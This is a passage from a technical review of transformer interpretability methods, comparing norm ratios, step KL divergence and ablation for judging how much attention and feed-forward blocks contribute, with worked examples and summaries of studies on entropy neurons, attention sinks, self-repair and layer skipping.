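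For feed-forward blocks alone, the JS divergence between p1 and p2 is more widely used. The hallucination detectors *ReDeEP* (2024) and *InterpDetect* (2025) both use it as a score. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) used it to profile Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, generate 600 questions about news articles published after the smaller model's training. They then gave the smaller model the relevant passages either by putting the text in the prompt or by training small adapters on it and inserting them into the feed-forward blocks.

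The adapters increased the average feed-forward divergence, with most of the increase in late layers. This makes sense, since the adapters changed the feed-forward blocks directly. The average was higher with the adapters than with the passages in the prompt, but the model answered only 9% of the questions correctly with the adapters, compared with 64% with the passages and 7% with no help.

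## Why the two measures can disagree

In an example layer, the residual stream enters as h = (2, 1, 0), attention adds a = (0, 0, 3), and the feed-forward block adds m = (−1, 1, 0). The vocabulary has three tokens. The stream's first entry is the logit for "Paris", its second is the logit for "London", and the logit for "Rome" is always zero. The third entry affects no logit directly.

Attention's addition has length 3 and the feed-forward addition has length 1.41, so attention has 68% of the norm share.

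If the model has no final normalization, the logits are (2, 1, 0) both before and after attention, so attention's step KL is zero. The feed-forward block changes them to (1, 2, 0), which raises the probability of "London" from 0.24 to 0.67 and gives a step KL of 0.42 nats.

With RMSNorm before the unembedding (and no learned scale), the readings are:

| Vector | "Paris" | "London" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
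| h | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| h + a | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| h + a + m | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Attention now has an effect because it lengthens the stream from 2.24 to 3.74. RMSNorm then divides every entry by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. The longer stream also weakens the feed-forward step's effect, which would have been 0.25 nats if attention had added nothing and m had stayed the same.

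| Measure | Attention | Feed-forward | Feed-forward share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the addition | 3 | 1.41 | 32% |
| Norm ratio | 1.34 | 0.38 | 22% |
| Step KL without final normalization | 0 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Step KL with RMSNorm | 0.028 | 0.085 | 75% |

So attention clearly dominates this layer by length, and the feed-forward block clearly dominates it by step KL.

### How KL weights directions

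For small changes there is a simple formula connecting the two measures. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from an exact expression for the KL divergence between two softmax distributions. In terms of logits, let A(z) = log Σ exp(z_v), and let p be the distribution with logits z. If the logits change by δz to give a distribution p′, then:

KL(p‖p′) = A(z + δz) − A(z) − p · δz

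The slope of A at z is p, so the right-hand side is the gap between A and the flat surface that touches it at z. For a small change, this gap depends on how sharply A curves. Expanding A(z + δz) to second order cancels the first two terms and leaves:

KL ≈ ½ δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δz

Here diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula expands to ½[Σ p(v)δz(v)² − (Σ p(v)δz(v))²], which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Step KL puts the newer distribution first, but the order makes no difference at this level of accuracy.

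In the example without normalization, the feed-forward block changes the logits by (−1, 1, 0). The formula gives 0.37 nats, about 13% below the true value of 0.42. If the change were a tenth as large, the error would be about 5%.

Without a final normalization, the unembedding gives the logit changes δz = W_U δh. Substituting this into the KL approximation gives ½ δhᵀGδh, where G = W_Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W_U. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the same kind of approximation for a softmax output. The squared norm, δhᵀδh, treats changes of equal length the same in every direction, while G weights each direction by how much it affects the current prediction.

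For the starting prediction (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), the weights along the three axes are 0.22, 0.18 and 0, and attention's entire addition lies along the third axis. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this weighting on the grounds that ordinary distance ignores the structure that the output distribution gives to the space.

This formula describes the last layer well, but readings from earlier layers also depend on the lens. Park and colleagues studied only the geometry of the softmax layer and left intermediate layers to future research.

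### Comparing a length with a squared length

The two measures can disagree partly because KL grows with the square of a small change, while the norm grows in proportion to it. A KL share therefore exaggerates differences between blocks compared with a norm share. If two additions point in equally important directions and one is twice as long, the longer one has a norm share of 67% but accounts for 80% of the total step KL.

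*Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (2013) defines the squared distance between two nearby distributions as twice their KL divergence. The square root of the step KL therefore behaves like a length, so comparing it with a norm is fairer. In the example with RMSNorm, using square roots reduces the feed-forward share from 75% to 64%. Attention has 68% of the norm, so the two measures still disagree about which block dominates.

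### Changes that barely affect the reading

An addition that raises every logit equally can have a large norm, but its step KL is zero because the logit changes have no variance.

An addition that points in the same direction as the stream also leaves the reading unchanged under RMSNorm, as attention's addition did in the earlier two-token example. To first order, RMSNorm removes the part of any small addition that is parallel to the stream and divides the rest by the stream's root mean square.

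A parallel addition that lengthens the stream can still affect the final prediction, because it makes later additions less effective. Suppose attention had added (2, 1, 0) in the example, doubling the stream to (4, 2, 0). Its step KL would be zero. The feed-forward addition of (−1, 1, 0) would then produce (3, 3, 0), a tie between "Paris" and "London". Without attention's addition, the same feed-forward addition would have produced (1, 2, 0) and put "London" ahead. Step KL attributes none of this effect to the block that lengthened the stream.

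A small change in the logits also produces little KL divergence when the prediction is nearly certain. With two tokens, the formula becomes ½p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one token and d is the change in their relative logit. A change of 0.5 gives about 0.031 nats when the tokens are equally likely, but only 0.00012 when one has a probability of 0.999. An average over a text therefore gives more weight to positions where the prediction is still uncertain. Where it is already nearly certain, both blocks can have tiny step KLs even if the vectors they add are long.

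Park and colleagues give an example of how this depends on the candidates. If nearly all the probability is on words such as "father" and "uncle", G has almost no weight in the direction from "father" to "mother", so a small addition in that direction barely changes the prediction. A large enough addition can still make "mother" the most likely word, but the approximation no longer holds at that size.

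### Neurons that regulate confidence

Real models also change their confidence by lengthening the residual stream vector. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies individual neurons in the last feed-forward block. A neuron here is one entry of the block's wide intermediate vector, and each neuron has a fixed output vector. The block's output, m, is the sum of these output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant vector.

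Some neurons in GPT-2 Small have unusually long output vectors but hardly change the relative logits. To find out where these vectors point, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, ranked by how strongly the unembedding scales each one. Roughly the last dozen of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits. The neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, which Stolfo and colleagues call the effective null space.

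Training with weight decay penalizes long output vectors, so a model would be unlikely to keep them if they did nothing. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these neurons work through the final normalization. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), first recomputing the normalization and then keeping its divisor fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six of the unusual neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor fixed, so much of their effect came from changing the length of the stream.

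These are known as entropy neurons because they change how spread out the prediction is but have little effect on which token ranks first. Stolfo and colleagues also found them in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly worsens predictions that were already correct but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

The neuron has a particularly large effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences in which 100 tokens appeared twice. In the second half, the model could predict the next token confidently by copying. When they held the neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

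The attention addition in the example works the same way and also shows why these neurons need long output vectors. If a were (0, 0, 0.3) instead of (0, 0, 3), it would lengthen the stream by less than 1%, and its step KL would fall by a factor of more than 2,000, rather than the 100 expected from squaring. The effect is larger if the stream already has a component in the same direction, because the new vector then adds directly to the stream's length.

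The result therefore depends heavily on the readout. Step KL computed with the final normalization includes the change in confidence, while direct logit attribution keeps the normalization divisor fixed and so attributes almost no effect to entropy neurons.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this fixed divisor introduces for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect. Fixing the divisor is therefore a poor approximation even for components not selected for their effect on length.

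Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced its varying divisor with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of three entropy neurons with their averages increased the loss before LayerNorm was removed but had no effect afterward. The model also became more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

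This strongly supports the explanation based on length. The neurons also became weaker in a control model that kept LayerNorm, so fine-tuning had some effect too. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of these neurons explains all the added confidence.

Not everything in the null space necessarily regulates confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that align with this part of the stream. Removing some of them changed the entropy much more than removing random features did, but removing others had a negligible effect. The paper also notes that this weakly read part of the stream accounts for a substantial portion of its norm.

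*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing entropy neurons switched models between relying on the prompt and relying on stored knowledge more often than removing random sets of neurons did. A detector based only on direct changes to the logits could easily miss this effect. The choice of measure matters in practice because FACTUM, a hallucination detector, uses a norm in place of a lens score.

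### Hidden directions that later attention needs

A block can also write information for later blocks in directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied this in LLaMa2 models and calls the 5% of directions with the weakest effect on the logits "dark". In LLaMa2 13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, that is 256 directions.

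The feed-forward block in layer 3 (counting from zero) adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the marker that opens each text. This is one of the massive activations that distort average norm ratios. Later attention heads use this position as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no useful information to move can put most of its weight there. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where other blocks erase it and write a prediction.

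Cancedda filtered the outputs of feed-forward blocks on 405 English prompts. Filtering layers 0 and 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other layer. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last, darkest 5% of directions.

To test what the dark, weakly read components do, Cancedda swapped them between different texts at the same position and layer. The opening marker's vector is identical in every text, so the swap changed only the other positions. After the swap, restoring the darkest 5% no longer produced a sharp improvement. The sharp improvement returned when Cancedda instead filtered only the opening marker. The dark directions in this model therefore seem mainly to maintain the sink rather than carry information about the particular text.

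In the generated samples, the model produced repetitive nonsense when Cancedda removed dark components after layer 3, but a coherent passage about grizzly bears when the filter kept those components and removed other directions.

Neither measure describes this addition well. The norm ratio correctly shows that the block added something large, but not what it is for. Step KL with final normalization would reflect the lower confidence at the opening marker, but that effect is bounded. In the three-token example, the prediction approaches an even split as a grows longer, yet the step KL never exceeds 0.19 nats. The benefit appears at other positions, where later heads avoid copying unwanted information, so a step KL measured at the opening marker can't include it.

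A vector's length may also exaggerate its importance, even when the attention sink is useful. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the residual stream vector at the first token normally grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to an attention head. In their version without LayerNorm, the length stayed between roughly 300 and 500, yet the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%. A model can therefore keep most of its attention sinks without a long vector. But this version had adapted during fine-tuning, which included a penalty on uneven lengths, so the original model may still depend on the long vector.

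### Short additions with large effects

A short update can also produce a large step KL. In LLaMa2 13B, the unembedding responds far more strongly to one direction than to any other, and Cancedda found that this direction closely tracks token frequency. A short update along it can raise or lower the probabilities of common words relative to rare ones across the whole vocabulary.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with this kind of effect, called token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by moving its prediction closer to the token frequencies in the training data. It does this by suppressing common tokens, which the model otherwise predicts more often than they occur.

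A large step KL from such a neuron might mean only that the model's prediction has become less confident, not that the block has retrieved a fact or found relevant information in the prompt. Comparing the change in each token's log-probability with the token's frequency would help identify these cases.

### Additions that matter later

An addition that doesn't change the current reading can still determine the answer. In the three-token example, the stream is (1, 2, 3) at the end of the layer. Suppose the next feed-forward block has a neuron that activates when the third entry is above 1 and adds the amount above 1 to the first entry. Ignoring normalization, this changes the stream to (3, 2, 3) and raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.24 to 0.71.

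If attention had added nothing and m were unchanged, the third entry would be zero, the neuron would stay off, and the model would predict "London". Yet attention's step KL without normalization is zero, while the later block has a step KL of 0.47 nats. The measure attributes the effect to the block that made the information readable, even though an earlier block supplied it.

Yu and colleagues describe the two roles of an addition as "value", in which it directly changes the logits, and "query", in which it helps activate neurons in a later feed-forward block. They divide the credit for an active neuron among the earlier additions in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation. In their example, the original token vector supplies 2 of a neuron's 3 units of activation and attention supplies 1, so attention gets a third of the neuron's credit.

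Proportional credit is a sensible way to recover some delayed effects, but it only works cleanly for active neurons in networks with a simple activation function. If two additions are both needed to switch a neuron on, removing either would remove the whole effect, so proportional credit understates how much the model depends on each.

The entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is a real example. Stolfo and colleagues found that it responds to induction heads, attention heads that detect repeated text and help copy what came next. The three strongest are in layers 5 and 6, while the entropy neuron is in layer 11, the last. When the researchers forced one of the layer 5 heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation dropped substantially. Doing the same to the other two heads brought it close to its level on text without repetition. A measurement at layer 5 could show how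 the heads there changed the prediction at that layer, but not how they would later reduce the model's confidence.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested early additions more directly using function vectors. To make one, Nadaf averaged the residual vectors at the last token of prompts with worked examples of a task, then subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tried this on 12 tasks, such as naming antonyms or capitals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

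The vectors worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, but the answers generally weren't readable with the logit lens until layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens's accuracy on the original prompt stayed below 10% at every layer, even when Nadaf counted the lens as correct if the right answer was in its top ten. On these tasks, adding the vector barely changed the lens's accuracy in Llama and Gemma models but sometimes changed it greatly in Mistral models.

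A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each entry, closed only 1 of the 14 gaps Nadaf tested it on. A small trained network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so some of the information was present in a form the lens couldn't decode. Every method failed in the other five cases.

These results are good evidence that an early vector can matter without pointing towards an answer token, but some of the gap between steering and the lens may come from how they were scored. For most tasks, Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to identify the answer's first token immediately. Function vectors are also added artificially, at up to five times their original strength, so the results show that early vectors can have this effect, but not how often a model's own blocks produce it.

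Delayed use may be common in the first half of a network. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) compared logit-lens readings with the final predictions of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, and found little progress towards the final prediction in the early-to-middle layers. Lad and colleagues cite other studies in which trained classifiers extract much more information from vectors at this depth than the logit lens does, and replacing those vectors changes the answer. They conclude that these layers build features for later use.

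The logit lens can miss information in earlier layers because their directions don't match the unembedding's. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares intermediate vectors with token vectors recorded at the same layer, which should help with this problem. This comparison is less likely to help with a vector that serves to activate a later neuron or provide an attention sink, since such a vector need not resemble any token.

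### Interpreting the four combinations

In the table, "high" and "low" describe a block's norm or step KL relative to the other block in the same layer. The table applies when the researcher measured both on the same tokens and applied the model's final normalization before each reading.

| Norm | Step KL | What we can conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The block made a large change to the stream and to the current prediction. | The change may be wrong, reflect only confidence or word frequency, or disappear in a later layer. |
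| High | Low | The block made a large change that had little effect on the current prediction. | A later block may need it, it may maintain an attention sink, or the prediction may already have been nearly certain. |
| Low | High | The block made a small change in a direction that strongly affects the current prediction. Its length is a poor reason to prune it. | The block may have tipped a close decision that depended mostly on earlier additions. |
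| Low | Low | The block did little at this point by either measure, so it is a good candidate for a removal test. | A small addition may still activate an important neuron later. |

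## Checking both measures by removing a block

Norm ratios and step KL (the divergence between the predictions read just before and just after a block) describe what a block adds while it stays in place. To find out how much the model depends on the block, researchers use ablation:

- they run the model on a text and record its final next-token distribution, p;
- they run it again, but replace the block's addition, a or m, with another vector;
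- they let all the later layers process the altered stream and record the new distribution, q;
- they compute KL(p‖q).

Ablation needs no lens, because both distributions are final outputs. If the text were sampled from the original model's predictions, KL(p‖q) would equal the average increase in loss caused by the replacement. On real text the increase can be larger or smaller, so it makes sense to report both the divergence and the change in loss. Some researchers instead report the change in one token's logit, which misses changes elsewhere in the distribution.

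### Choosing a replacement

Setting a block's addition to zero is the simplest way to remove the block, but it also removes anything the block adds on every text. Later layers may depend on that constant part, so zeroing can damage the model even when the block contributes nothing specific to the prompt.

Mean ablation replaces what a block adds to the residual stream with the average of its additions over many texts. Because this keeps the constant part of the block's output, it does not detect contributions that are important but always the same, such as the large-norm vector that maintains an attention sink at the beginning-of-sequence token. The average may also be unlike any vector the block produces.

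Resample ablation replaces the vector the block adds with the one it adds on another prompt. Later layers then receive a realistic vector, but it carries the other prompt's content. The model's output may therefore change because the right information is missing or because the wrong information is present.

A simplified case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a block's contribution to the correct answer's logit has mean μ and standard deviation σ across prompts, and later layers pass it on unchanged. The average squared change in the logit is μ² + σ² for zeroing, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling from an unrelated prompt. For two made-up blocks, this gives:

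| Replacement | Steady block (μ = 5, σ = 1) | Variable block (μ = 0, σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 9 |
| Mean | 1 | 9 |
| Another prompt | 2 | 18 |

Zeroing makes the steady block look almost three times as important as the variable one, while the other two methods make the variable block look nine times as important as the steady one.

Guo and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They measured how replacing each of the model's 24 blocks affected the margin between the correct answer and a wrong one on factual prompts. The first feed-forward block had the ninth-largest effect when they zeroed each block's addition, but the largest under their method of swapping in additions from similar prompts. On their scale, the swaps had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the block's addition from "Cologne Carnival can be found in"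 moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

The result of a swap also depends on which prompt supplies the vector. The first feed-forward block scored 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (ownership versus location, for example). The score fell to 0.081 when the relation was the same. Using prompts about the same subject reduced the score of the attention block in layer 9 (counting from zero) from 0.067 to 0.014. A swap can only reveal the effect of content that differs between the prompts, so a study that always kept the subject fixed would largely miss this attention block's effect.

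### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the direct effect of replacing a block's addition from the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other block's addition stays at its original value. Direct logit attribution approximates this effect if the final normalization's divisor stays fixed and the replacement itself contributes little to the output. The total effect also includes the response of later blocks, which recompute their additions from the altered stream. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

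Suppose attention raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 relative to "London", the only other token. A later feed-forward block responds by lowering it by 1, so the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.73. Removing attention has these effects:

| What happens to the later block | Relative logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" | KL from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| It still subtracts 1 (direct effect) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
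| It has nothing to counteract and subtracts 0 (total effect) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The later block's response halves the change in the logit, from 2 to 1. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that change, so it falls by about three-quarters.

Later layers can also turn a small direct effect into a large total effect. Guo and colleagues swapped the addition of GPT-2 Small's first feed-forward block, then reset the late blocks' additions at that position to their original values. The reset undid 82% of the swap's effect, measured by the squared change in the answer's margin. Most of the early block's influence therefore passed through late blocks, which helps explain why direct logit attribution ranked it only 11th.

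### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a block might also disrupt the blocks that depend on it. They tested this on a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. They replaced each block's addition with its addition from other prompts, averaging over 15 of them because individual replacements gave very different results. They measured the effect on the logit of the model's top token, relative to the average logit.

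On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention addition in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the top token. They call this the Hydra effect, and the more general term is self-repair.

Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the top token's logit, contributed to the recovery by lowering it less after the researchers removed an attention block that had promoted the token. At middle depths, the responses of attention and feed-forward blocks together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the response in early layers, while feed-forward blocks accounted for almost all of the response to replacements at layer 23.

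In the two-token example, the later block subtracts less because there is less to counteract, and this alone makes the total effect smaller than the direct one. The feed-forward response therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a backup for the missing block.

Self-repair can change which block seems to dominate. If attention contributes 2 logits and later blocks make up for 70% of that when it is removed, ablation shows an effect of only 0.6 logits. A feed-forward block that contributes 1 logit, with no compensation from later blocks, would appear more important. The distortion could be even greater for KL. If later blocks reversed 70% of the change in every logit, the KL divergence would fall by about 91% for small changes. But McGrath and colleagues measured only the top token, so their results don't show how much of the whole distribution recovers.

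Patrawala and colleagues found a similar response between neighbouring layers. Normally, each layer's addition partly opposes the previous layer's. When they removed the previous layer's addition from the next layer's input, the next layer instead added a vector that partly pointed in the same direction as the removed one. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that the altered input is unlike the inputs the model receives in ordinary use, so the response may be separate from the normal opposition between layers.

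They also found that feed-forward additions tended to oppose those of the attention block and the feed-forward block before them, while attention additions tended to reinforce one another. Feed-forward blocks therefore probably do most of the correcting, as the results from the Chinchilla model also suggest. This complicates ablating feed-forward blocks, because removing one may leave an earlier block's addition uncorrected, and some of the damage would then come from that earlier block.

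Researchers can check for self-repair by measuring each later block's direct contribution before and after the replacement, as McGrath and colleagues did. Unless those contributions stay about the same, a small total effect isn't good evidence that the block does little.

### When a projection or a swap misleads

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers, handles questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" They used the unembedding to build a detection direction that points from confident opening words such as "The" towards cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". They projected each block's addition onto this direction and compared the averages for invented and real entities.

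Over the whole network, the difference was 42.3 for feed-forward blocks and 7.5 for attention blocks. By this measure, feed-forward blocks carry 5.66 times as much of the signal. But zeroing attention in different ranges of layers gave these results:

| Attention removed | Refusals on invented entities | Correct answers on real entities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| Layers 20–25 | 65% | 100% |
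| Layers 17–25 | 75% | 95% |
| Layers 13–25 | 5% | 0% |

The projections did not predict the collapse when the range began at layer 13, because they measure only the difference between invented and real entities along one direction. The model also needs attention to produce coherent text.

The model also may not use a signal even when its projection is large. When Galeone and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream along the detection direction, the model still predicted "Nor", the beginning of "Norlandia", with essentially the same probability. Feed-forward blocks contributed most of this signal, although it barely affected the prediction. Attention was essential for answering, even though it contributed little of the signal.

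The samples were small. Another test in the study with the same 60% baseline used 20 invented entities, and in a set that size the rise from 60% to 75% would be only three more refusals. Galeone and colleagues didn't remove attention from layers 13–16 alone, so the collapse might depend on those four layers or on the total number of blocks removed.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used interchange, which replaces the residual stream itself instead of a block's addition to it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 36-layer vision-language model from Alibaba, 197 pairs of images. Each pair had a normal image and one edited to change a count, such as an ostrich with three legs. While the model processed the normal image, they replaced the stream at the last prompt token with the stream from the edited image, then measured how far this moved the model's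 logits towards the new count.

Replacing the stream moved the margin by 0.067 at the input to layer 27, by 0.227 after the layer's attention block, and by 0.223 after its feed-forward block. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute a change of +0.160 to attention and −0.003 to the feed-forward block. They found no comparable gain from attention in layers 26 or 28.

When the researchers replace the stream before attention, the block still draws on the normal image at all the other positions. When they replace it after attention, the stream already contains what attention moved from the edited image. The gain of 0.160 from attention therefore measures the information that the block brought to the last position in this layer. It is more than half of the total shift of 0.301 from replacing the stream at the end of the network.

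The feed-forward result is not informative, because the block uses only the vector at its own position. Given the edited image's h + a, it computes the same m as it did for the edited image. Replacing the stream just before or just after the block therefore gives the same final output, apart from rounding errors, so the measured feed-forward gain would be close to zero even if the block were essential. A researcher could test the block by swapping in m alone and leaving h + a unchanged.

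Replacing the output of one block at a time avoids this problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* does this in Qwen3-4B, using 71 pairs of prompts about choices between earlier and later rewards. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the feed-forward blocks in layers 35 and 31. When the task was classifying time horizons, the test instead identified a group of feed-forward blocks in layers 8–11. A ranking from ablation therefore depends on the task, just as a norm ratio depends on the tokens used to measure it.

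### When change and benefit differ

The last feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small is a convenient test case, because no later block can compensate for its removal. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* groups tokens by how many of seven particular neurons in that block are active. These neurons are usually on, and the paper describes them as agreeing when all seven are active and as losing their consensus when none are. The KL values given earlier, from zeroing the whole block, belong to the two extremes, which also differ in other ways:

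| Average result | None of the seven active | All seven active |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the block's addition | 194 | 70 |
| KL between outputs with and without the block | 0.414 | 0.212 |
| Increase in perplexity without the block | 43.3% | 10.1% |
| Correct token's probability with the block, relative to without it | 1.15 times | 0.85 times |

The perplexity increases correspond to loss increases of 0.36 nats when none of the neurons are active and 0.10 nats when all seven are. Measured by loss, the block therefore helps almost four times as much in the first group, although the KL is only twice as large. If the next tokens had followed the full model's predictions exactly, the KL and the loss increase would have matched. With all seven neurons active, the loss increase was less than half the KL, so much of the block's effect on the distribution did not improve predictions.

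Removing the block from tokens where all seven neurons are active increases perplexity by 10.1%, so the block helps on average for these tokens. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the block's contribution is noise there, which is based on the block lowering the correct token's probability.

Both results can be true if the 0.85 comes from comparing average probabilities. Suppose a block lowers the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.7 at one position and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 at another. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.375, but the average loss also falls, by 0.68 nats, because log-probability heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues found an entropy neuron in this block that produces this kind of tradeoff.

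The grouping by seven neurons did not carry over cleanly to GPT-2 Medium or Large. But the difference between KL and benefit doesn't depend on that grouping, and any ablation study can check for it by reporting the change in loss alongside KL.

### Skipping blocks to shrink a model

Early layer-skipping experiments suggested that models could do without almost any single layer. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that perplexity barely increased unless they removed the first. In 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped neighbouring ones and found that models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust.

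Neither experiment separated attention from feed-forward blocks. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, did so in Llama 2 by skipping blocks in the last third of the layers, without further training. Skipping a block has the same effect as setting its addition to zero. The scores below are averages over four question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

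| Blocks removed from the last third of layers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Feed-forward | 43.4 | 48.2 |
| Both | 42.1 | 45.4 |

By this average, late attention blocks seem largely dispensable, unlike late feed-forward blocks. But much of the difference comes from benchmarks such as HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. In the 7B model, removing these attention blocks lowered the HellaSwag score from 78.6 to 77.0, while removing the feed-forward blocks lowered it to 52.5.

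The order reversed on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Removing attention lowered the 7B model's score from 46.6 to 39.4, while removing feed-forward blocks lowered it only to 43.9. The 13B model's score fell from 55.4 to 51.3 without attention and to 53.4 without feed-forward blocks. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose after either kind of removal, so the average understates the damage to other scores.

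When Tyukin and colleagues also kept the last layer intact, removing feed-forward blocks lowered MMLU scores more than removing attention did. But on the other three benchmarks, their scores for removing feed-forward blocks are identical to those for removing whole layers. This looks like a copying error, so the result needs an independent check.

The 2026 interventions also suggest that late attention can matter a great deal on particular tasks. Layer 27 in the Qwen vision-language model and layer 24 in Qwen3-4B are both in the last third of their models' 36 layers. Pruning late attention from these models because of Llama 2's benchmark averages might remove the blocks that mattered most for counting objects or choosing between rewards.

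Csordás and colleagues (2025) mainly add a distinction between a layer's effect on the current prediction and its effect on later computation. When they skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, they found that late layers mattered for the prediction but had little influence on what later layers added. To capture rare uses of a layer, they recorded the largest relative change in each later layer's addition across all positions in ten maths problems.

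A second experiment skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. Ablating a late layer at only the last position should therefore capture most of its effect. For an early layer, the same test would miss the information that later positions take from earlier ones.

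Csordás and colleagues measured changes in the output by the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities, because it gave clearer plots than KL divergence. This distance depends mostly on likely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the distance hardly changes, but the KL divergence grows by about 0.007 nats, and many such tokens could together add a lot to it. Their finding that early and late layers matter about equally for the current prediction might therefore not hold under KL.

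If late layers mostly affect the prediction directly, step KL should track the effect of removing a layer more closely for late layers than for early ones. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual blocks, whose direct and total effects correlated well only in late layers. But Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers, so their results don't show whether step KL would correctly rank the attention and feed-forward blocks within a late layer.

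## Whether attention means context and feed-forward means memory

The inference that attention-dominated layers draw on the prompt and feed-forward-dominated layers draw on memory rests on two premises:

- attention is the only route between positions, so whatever a model takes from elsewhere in the prompt must pass through an attention block;
- feed-forward blocks store what the model learned in training and add it to the stream when a matching input arrives.

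The first premise follows from the architecture, but it implies only that context must come through attention, not that everything attention carries is context. The second premise is an empirical claim about trained models.

### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

The second premise goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the feed-forward addition as a sum over neurons:

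m = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the block's input and f is its non-linear function. The "key" kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to x, and the "value" vᵢ is the neuron's fixed output vector.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in a time range, and another to text about TV shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers more often matched topics.

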